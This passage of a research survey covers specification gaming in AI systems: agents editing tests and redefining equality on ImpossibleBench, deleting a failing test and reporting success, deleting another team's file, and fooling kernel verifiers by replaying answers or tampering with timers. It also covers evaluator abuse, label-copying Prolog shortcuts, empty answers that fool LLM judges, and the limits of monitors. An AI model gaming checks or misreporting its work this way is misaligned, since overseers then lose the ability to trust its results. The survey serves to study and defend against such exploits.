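Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of the ambiguity by making the honest pass rate zero. They started with two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs in large Python projects. They then used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. A *one-off* change replaces one expected value, such as changing the correct value of f(2) from 4 to 5. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and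 adds the contradictory one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the specification, to leave the tests alone and, in the strictest version, to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests on both the known correct fix and the unchanged program, and discarded any alteration that either program passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

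GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents used four methods:

- editing the tests
- recognising a particular test and returning the answer it wanted
- counting calls, so that the same input could give a different answer the second time
- redefining what "equal" means

In an *ImpossibleBench* example of the last method, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 created an object that compares as equal to any string. On another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, worked out that the altered test made no sense, reversed the test anyway and said so in its summary. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

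An agent is very unlikely to pass a conflicting test by accident, since no ordinary function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the impossible tasks also fell almost to zero. Honest mistakes should be about as common whether or not the agent can see the tests, so they can explain very few of the passes.

Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, because an agent may take an odd test as a correction to the specification, particularly when the specification is a loosely written bug report. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated option names for a database connection. It first wrote code that preferred the new names, as asked. When that code failed the altered test, it changed the code to prefer the old names and gave "backward compatibility" as the reason. *ImpossibleBench* leaves open whether this was an excuse or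 real confusion. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. Monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, the reverse of the pattern in SpecBench. The two results are compatible. A cheating agent still has to pass the unaltered tests, so a weak model can get a low cheating rate by failing them. On SpecBench, the same lack of skill produces a larger gap. Capability wasn't the only influence, since the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

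### What reduced the cheating

The table shows how three changes affected GPT-5 on conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The results varied between models. With the strictest prompt, o3's rate was still 33% on LiveCodeBench. The option to stop lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% on SWE-bench but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

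Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. An agent can still recognise a read-only test and return the expected answer. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

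Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, independently built similar tasks, with one wrong test and a command for giving up, among eight settings that mostly did not involve programming. Letting models give up, or telling them not to use a particular exploit, again reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, with the largest increases on coding tasks. The trained models may have learned this from loopholes in their training tasks, but the experiment didn't test that.

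Agents can also copy cheats from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A search that keeps failed candidates in a shared archive could therefore spread an exploit even after the verifier has rejected it.

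### Judging conduct instead of results

An agent that cheats on impossible tasks may behave well when an honest solution exists. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

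| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top isn't firm, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% can't be compared with GPT-5's 76%, which comes from the impossible tasks, where an honest agent could never pass.

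According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

This definition concerns what the agent did, whereas a held-out gap compares two results. The agent did free the space, so further tests of free space would show no gap. The database with the disconnected features has a gap of 65 points, but its agent didn't tamper with anything or cross a boundary. The lookup-table compiler meets the definition and also has a held-out gap.

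Judging conduct answers the objection about ordinary error fairly well, since a bug alone doesn't count as cheating. But it requires a clear rule about what the agent may do and a reliable way to detect violations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies such a rule by counting actions that are prohibited or outside the task's scope. A language model looks for these actions in the record of each run. Because it may miss some, the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

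An unclear rule can make an agent look worse than it is. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine and did not say so at the end. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used no engine in five attempts and lost them all. At least some of the apparent cheating therefore depended on the ambiguity of the instructions, but if Astra thought the engine was allowed, it had no obvious reason to leave it out of its report.

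Everyday coding work often has no separate set of tests, so the agent's conduct may be the only thing to examine. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a failing test it hadn't managed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Running the remaining tests could not have revealed this.

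## Searching for faster programs: output comparisons and timing scores

A search for faster programs must measure whether each candidate gives the right output and how long it takes to run. Many recent searches produce *kernels*, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors (GPUs). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

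The usual test set is KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks from researchers at Stanford. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and asks for a faster program with the same output. The verifier runs both programs on random inputs and compares the results. In *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which follows the same approach, a candidate gets five random inputs and passes if every number in its output satisfies

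|output − reference| < 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

The verifier allows a tolerance because a good kernel may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. If the candidate passes, the verifier times it and divides the reference's running time by the candidate's to get the speedup.

This scoring favours degenerate solutions more strongly than the scoring in program repair does. A patch that deletes code gets the same score as a proper fix if both pass the tests. A kernel that skips the computation and still passes gets a higher score than one that does the computation, because it runs faster.

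### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models translate PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then make the kernels faster. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

Sakana also released the kernels, so other people could run them. Import AI reports that a Twitter user examined some and found they were bogus. According to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), another user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. The evaluation had a flaw that let some kernels pass without doing the required computation.

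Sakana apologised and promised a revised paper. In its correction, which now appears above the original announcement in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company added that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had by then closed many of the loopholes.

METR had described one such exploit earlier the same month. A kernel allocated memory for its output and apparently received the block where the reference program had just left the correct answer, so it could return that answer without calculating anything. METR noticed because the kernel ran far too fast.

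Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49.

Only part of that drop was due to cheating. Most of the nearly 90 tasks listed as contaminated are there only because a language model judged the reference program inefficient. In one, the reference multiplies by a diagonal matrix as if it were full, even though every entry off the diagonal is zero. A kernel that just scaled each row ran 51 times as fast. Its method is sound, and the speedup is large because the reference is inefficient.

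The same kernel does have a fault that KernelBench could not catch, because it tested each task on inputs of a single shape. If the length of a row isn't a multiple of 128, the kernel also writes zeros past the end of the row, where they can overwrite the start of the next one. Robust-kbench tests kernels with several input shapes and several sets of starting values.

### A task whose correct answer is always zero

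Some tasks were faulty in a way that better testing could not repair. One is KernelBench's Gemm_Max_Subtract_GELU, whose source code appears in Sakana AI's online archive of kernels. The input is a table with 128 rows of 512 numbers, and the reference program does four things to it:

1. It multiplies the table by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, which gives 1,024 numbers per row.
2. It keeps only the largest number in each row.
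3. It subtracts the row's mean.
4. It applies GELU, a smooth function common in neural networks, which maps zero to zero.

Suppose a row contains 3, 7 and 2 after the first step. The second step keeps only the maximum, 7. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the third step gives 7 − 7 = 0, and GELU leaves it at 0. The same happens in every row for any ordinary input.

The reference performs about 67 million multiplications in the first step alone. A program that ignores its input and writes 128 zeros performs none and passes every random test. A search has produced such a program. The code in kernelbench-evo's *2.80. GEMM Max-Reduce Mean-Subtraction GELU* returns zeros, with a comment explaining that the whole calculation reduces to GELU(0).

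The program is correct in the sense that it computes the function the task specifies, and an engineer who found this calculation in a real system would be right to delete it. But the task's author presumably wanted a fast way to carry out the four steps. Because the steps cancel out, comparing outputs cannot test whether a program performs them. The only fix is to change the task or remove it.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that three of the 250 tasks, including this one, always output zero, and excluded them. At least one more task in the original version had a constant output. It applied softmax, which rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, to lists of one number, so the result was always 1. Lange and colleagues show a kernel for this task that does the calculation, discards the result and writes the constant. It ran 124 times as fast as the reference,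 probably because the compiler removed the unused calculation.

METR's filters were broader and removed 45 of the 250 tasks. They excluded tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the random input, and tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program that returns only zeros passes any task of the second kind, even if the correct outputs vary.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports replacing tasks only when they could not be fixed. The other tasks were repaired by reordering operations that cancelled out or restoring missing ones, so that the output would depend on the input again. This keeps more of the benchmark, but each repaired task needs another check that its output varies with the input.

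### Shortcuts that work only on the test inputs

A task with a sensible formula can also have an easy answer on the inputs that the verifier uses. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's standard test, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, drew inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, with a reported speedup of 374x.

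The kernel did this only when the input had exactly the shape used in the test. It ran a correct ReLU for any other shape, so testing more shapes would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shape and tested the original inputs, those inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and those inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught most of the failures.

They kept the shapes fixed because tailoring a kernel to one shape is a normal and legitimate way to make it faster, so their tests would miss a fault like the overwritten rows. Whether that fault matters depends on where the kernel will run, and a verifier for general-purpose kernels has to vary both. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used additional test cases, written by a language model and checked by hand, and concluded that KernelBench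 overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

Random inputs can accidentally make the correct answer constant. One task in *Omokage* (2026) asked for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. Link lengths were random values from 0 to 256, which gave each point about 25 links of length zero. Those links connected the whole network, so every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this, and their solutions ran 24 to 78 times above the benchmark's upper bound on performance. After the researchers switched to measured delays between computers on the internet, no solution to this task exceeded the bound.

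Using a fairer PyTorch reference changed the headline figures more than improving the correctness tests did. GPT-5.5's average speedup in *KernelBench-Verified* fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The new tests alone affected 11.6% of the tasks. Another 21.2% changed only because Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use a faster arithmetic mode available on modern GPUs, and 2.4% changed for both reasons.

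### False running times

A kernel can produce the right output and still cheat on the timing score. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, flagged and rejected 589 (14.5%) of its coding agent's submissions. The table gives the four most common reasons.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task asks for | 259 | 6.4% |
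| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a part of the GPU's queue that the timer doesn't record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving answers during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

Lowering precision, the most common exploit, is also the most debatable. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) points out that its benchmark allows lower precision if the output stays within the tolerance, but adopts a stricter rule. The other three exploits involve what surrounds the calculation, so adding random inputs would not stop them.

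*CompoundingKernel* also shows how much checking a careful team now does. Before submitting a kernel, the authors twice tested the exact file with extra shapes, special input values and 16 random seeds, and counted a timeout as a failure. They also checked separately for kernels that didn't do real work on every call.

A simple calculation can expose some false times. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. One common GPU can do at most 990 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the job needs at least

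137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds.

Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, which is less than 0.138, so the minimum runtime is 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a shorter measured time has probably skipped work or interfered with the timing.

But the limit assumes a particular way of doing the calculation, and a better method may need fewer operations. In another *Omokage* task, five models replaced the standard method for solving a set of equations with one that repeatedly refines a guess. The fastest ran at 54 times the limit. The refining method works well on matrices whose diagonal entries are large enough. All the test matrices were of that type, and the task description included this information. *Omokage* counts this as reward hacking because the method is slow or fails on other matrices, but it could equally be called good use of the information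 provided.

### A ceiling on believable scores

When nobody knows the true limit, researchers sometimes guess one from earlier results. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) did this for CloudCast, a task of searching for a program that plans cheap data transfers between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars.

Sakarvadia and colleagues read the programs and found that some tried to use the evaluator to test many plans and pick the best, instead of planning the transfers from the information provided. These programs located the evaluator by searching the list of functions running at the time. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most, while the ones that gamed the evaluation typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015.

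A score of 0.01 corresponds to a cost of $99, and a score of 0.015 to about $66. The filter therefore automatically discards any program that cuts the best genuine cost by more than about a third, even though a search for new algorithms is meant to find such programs. The problem itself doesn't limit scores to 0.01, which is only the best that a few language models had managed so far.

The gamed programs may even be evidence against the ceiling. If they used the evaluator only to compare plans, and its prices were correct, then the plans they chose did cost less than $66. A legitimate program might find the same plans by calculating the prices itself. The filter also passes any gamed program that scores below 0.015, and the word "typically" suggests that some did.

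The study's purpose was to compare search methods, and the filter is a reasonable precaution for that, since a few gamed scores could distort every average. In a search for a better transfer algorithm, it would be safer to use 0.015 as a signal for someone to read the program.

### A second agent that reads each program

Reading programs by hand is slow. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a framework that automates this step. After a coding agent edits a program and the verifier scores it, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If the second agent suspects an exploit, Vesper never uses the program as a parent for later ones, so the exploit should not spread through the population.

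They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles in a square. They ran each setup twice, with the same limit on how much text the models could process. In some runs, the agents also had a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best sum with review | Best sum without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
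| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the results of the stronger model, but their figures don't support this. The best sum was the same with review as without it in one setup, and lower with review in the other three. When the stronger model had no database, it produced 338 programs with review and 452 without review, because reviewing uses part of the budget. With only two runs each, the differences could also be due to chance.

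Review did keep false scores out of the results. Without review, the stronger model's highest recorded "sum of radii" was more than 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues later removed such scores by discarding every sum above 3.

Unlike the CloudCast filter, this threshold can't discard a real solution. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, 26 circles have the largest sum of radii when they are all the same size, so the sum can't exceed

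√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

On this problem, one line of arithmetic was enough to remove the obvious exploits. An agent that reads code would be more useful where no such bound exists, or where an exploit produces a believable score.

The second agent also makes mistakes, and Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many. It flagged none of the roughly 375 programs from the weaker model, so it probably rarely flags simple, legitimate programs. The stronger model's programs may be harder to judge, and the second agent ran on the weaker of the two models.

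Two studies of kernels suggest caution in using language models as checkers. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine 453 kernels that had passed all their tests and run faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, but two of those were legitimate. Lange and colleagues used language models to predict whether a kernel would compile, use memory correctly and give accurate results. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, on sets of only 30 kernels.

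Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing programs are exploits, and the reviewer catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the legitimate programs. It removes 80 exploits and 45 legitimate programs, so more than a third of the programs it removes are legitimate. An unusual method is probably more likely to look suspicious than a routine one, so the 45 could include the best ideas. The remaining 20 exploits are only 2.3% of the surviving programs, but if they have the highest scores, the search will choose them as parents first.

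### Penalties and weighted sums

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for people who write verifiers for AlphaEvolve, covers many of the same problems. It warns that if the score is a weighted sum of several measures, the search may raise one and neglect the others. It suggests reducing that measure's weight, though finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs.

A penalty can also be too small, as in the earlier example of the two overlapping squares. Suppose the score for a kernel is

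speedup − w × share of tests failed,

with w set to 5. A correct kernel with a speedup of 1.5 scores 1.5. A faulty one that runs ten times as fast and fails one test in five scores 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 9. The penalty takes away only 1 point, while skipping part of the work gained 8.5. The correct kernel wins only if w is above 42.5.

Google Cloud recommends increasing the weight, w, substantially in such cases. But the required weight depends on how much a candidate can gain by breaking the rule, and a speedup has no obvious maximum. If a faulty kernel had the ReLU shortcut's speedup of 374 and failed one test in five, w would need to exceed 1,862.

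Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* offers a blunter option, which is to score programs −10,000 or −100,000 if they fail basic checks or game the verifier. It also recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five. Adding partial credit directly to the speedup would bring back the problem of the faulty kernel. One way to avoid this is to score a failing program as the share of tests it passed minus 1, and a correct program as its speedup. The faulty kernel then scores −0.2, which is above the −1 for failing every test but below the score of any correct program.

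Several of Google's other suggestions address the exploits above. Banning code that inspects the running program would have stopped the CloudCast trick, and keeping the scoring code in a separate file makes it harder to exploit. Google also suggests treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a stored answer. That rule would work poorly for the original KernelBench, where dozens of tasks legitimately ran that fast. The ReLU task took 13 microseconds until the Stanford lab enlarged its input.

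Google also recommends fixing random seeds, so that the same program always gets the same score, and testing the winning programs on held-out data. The held-out test matters more when the seeds are fixed, because a search can fit its programs to fixed inputs. The test must also include inputs of a different kind from those used in the search. The ReLU shortcut would have passed again on new random numbers between 0 and 1, but a single negative number would have exposed it.

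## Rule-learning puzzles: a checker that accepts a list of answers

The false ReLU kernel passed because the test inputs happened to contain no negative numbers. In a rule-learning puzzle, a model sees labelled examples and has to state a general rule that explains the labels. It doesn't have to rely on a chance gap in the tests, because it can copy a passing answer from the question. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models repeat the labels instead of stating a rule, and that a common type of verifier accepts this.

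### The train puzzles

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. For each puzzle, a program picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car". It generates trains whose cars vary in colour, length and other properties, and uses the rule to label each train eastbound or westbound. The model gets the trains' descriptions and labels and has to write a rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The benchmark has 20 levels, and the harder ones generally have more trains, more properties and longer hidden rules.

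The verifier runs the model's answer as a program on the trains in the puzzle, rather than comparing it with the hidden rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The answer passes if it labels every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound.

The study's test code, posted on Hugging Face under the account lukashelff, includes a small example with four trains of one car each.

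| Train | Car | Colour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0_1 | red | eastbound |
| train1 | car1_1 | blue | westbound |
| train2 | car2_1 | red | eastbound |
| train3 | car3_1 | blue | westbound |

One passing answer is the rule

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. Another is the list

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).`

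Both answers make train0 and train2 eastbound. Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so both also give the right result for train1 and train3. They differ only on a train outside the puzzle. If a fifth train has a red car, the rule makes it eastbound and the list does not.

Finding the rule can be much harder with twenty trains than with four, though copying the labels is hardly more difficult.

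### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues detect lists by running the same answer on a second puzzle that is identical except for the names of the trains and cars. They call this *isomorphic perturbation testing*. For example, train0 to train3 might become t17, t42, t58 and t63, and their cars would also get new names but keep their colours.

The rule still works, because t17 and t58 have red cars and the other two have blue ones. The list now refers to trains that don't exist, so it classifies none of the four as eastbound and is wrong about t17 and t58. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

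The new names have to be fresh. If the test only swapped the names train0 and train2, the list would still be right. The cars need new names as well, because some models disguised their lists as rules. In the small puzzle, a disguised list would be

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; has_car(T, car2_1).`

where the semicolon means "or". It looks like a rule about cars, but each car belongs to only one train, so it picks out the same two trains as before.

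The test code includes a third shortcut, "a train is eastbound if it is not westbound", which names no train or car, so renaming alone would not break it. It passes the original verifier because the answer runs alongside the puzzle's westbound labels and can look them up. The renamed version omits those labels, so no train counts as westbound. The shortcut then classifies all four trains as eastbound and fails on the two blue ones.

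Renaming does not catch every list. Suppose train0's red car is short and train2's is long. The answer "it has a car that is red and short, or one that is red and long" passes both versions, even though it just describes the two eastbound trains in turn. In a large puzzle, a model could describe every eastbound train this way. The published shortcut counts would leave out such answers, so the true number of lists may be higher.

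A held-out check could catch most of them, because the benchmark's generator has the hidden rule and can label new trains. But the check would also reject some reasonable answers. If both red cars were short and both blue ones long, "has a short car" would fit the four labels as well as "has a red car", and the model could not determine which rule the generator had used. More examples would make such ties rarer.

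### How often models gave lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, with 250 puzzles in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows some of the results for the hardest tier. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the original verifier would have reported.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Score from the original verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
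| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original verifier would have ranked GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, well above GPT-5. It would have given Nano 71% on the second-hardest tier and 77% on the hardest, although the share of genuine rules fell from 12% to 3%.

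About 92% of shortcuts came from the two harder tiers. That figure mostly reflects GPT-5 Nano, which produced nearly three quarters of the total, but GPT-5 Mini's shortcuts were similarly concentrated in those tiers.

GPT-5 Mini also gave more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go towards finding exploits. A later and larger set of results, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, shows that shortcuts don't always increase with effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. GPT-5 Nano gave 70, 368 and 325. Invalid answers may explain part of Nano's drop at high effort, since only 85% of its outputs were valid Prolog, down from 99%.

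The leaderboard also weakens the study's main claim about the cause. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the models they classed as not trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems, and concluded that the behaviour is specific to models with this training. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models known to have had this kind of training gave no shortcuts either. Of the 56 model settings on the leaderboard, 30 have no shortcuts. One of these, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 81% of the puzzles, about as many as GPT-5. Only nine settings have more than ten shortcuts, and eight of those are OpenAI models. The training may be necessary for frequent shortcuts, but it isn't sufficient.

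### Training against each verifier

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original verifier and the other with the renamed version. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

When the original verifier was the reward, its score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart out of a possible 10. When the renamed version was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

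The comparison uses one run of each kind with a fairly small model, so the timing could easily differ in other settings. But the two runs differed only in the verifier, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The fix also adds little work, because the verifier runs the same answer on a puzzle with different names. The SLR-Bench dataset now supplies both versions, and according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the field called "validation_program" holds the renamed one.

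### Judges that accept empty answers

Renaming works because the puzzle has a precise logical structure. When code can't compare two answers reliably, developers often ask a language model, called a *judge*, to decide whether an answer matches a reference. A judge can accept answers that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. A model built for checking answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

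A flaw in the judge matters in training only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They used 14 known types of empty answer, 13 of them from *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, including a lone opening brace, a fake system notice and a bare claim to be correct. Their measure for each type is its *exposure*:

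exposure = 256 × p × a.

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that are empty before training, a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts an empty answer, and 256 is the number of answers per training step. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards per step that empty answers would earn at the start of training.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced answers of any of the 14 types on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples that included varying amounts of such answers, then trained it on mathematics problems with the judge as the only reward.

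In six of the runs, they planted only two types of empty answer, chosen so that the type with the higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two factors. The table shows one run for each pair of types.

| Planted answer | Share of answers (p) | Accepted (a) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
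| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| | | | | |
| Lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| | | | | |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

In the first two pairs, the policy first exploited the answer the judge accepted less often, because it produced that answer several times as often as the other. In the third pair, it first exploited the answer it had produced less often. Exposure correctly predicted which answer the policy would exploit first in all six runs.

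The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the policy came to exploit a flaw. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest starting share in two. Exposure was only slightly better than acceptance rate at predicting whether a flaw would be exploited at all. On the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for acceptance rate.

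A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge assessed 97.9% of these answers correctly, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was built from assessed 93.3% correctly, and the policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm compares the answers in a group of eight, and an accepted answer counts for more when few others in its group pass. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, the weight of each accepted answer is

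√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives weights of about 1.8 and 0.7. The same empty answer therefore changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In the run with the opening brace, the policy began to exploit "Thought process:" 10 steps later and had switched to it by the end, because the judge accepted it more often. Lyu and colleagues also repeated the training in two runs with a rule that banned the first exploit. The policy found another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original.

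These predictions cover one small policy, 300 training steps and flaws that people had already catalogued. In the main runs, the planted answers also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a policy would normally see.

### A message full of code

An exploit in Gaia2, a benchmark for AI assistants, was not on any such list. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and other apps. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. Ordinary code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text, such as the content of a message.

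Froger and colleagues then used this verifier as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent only has to send the user one message with the answer, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message in which the agent said it had counted the events, then added long, convoluted nested conditions that never named anyone.

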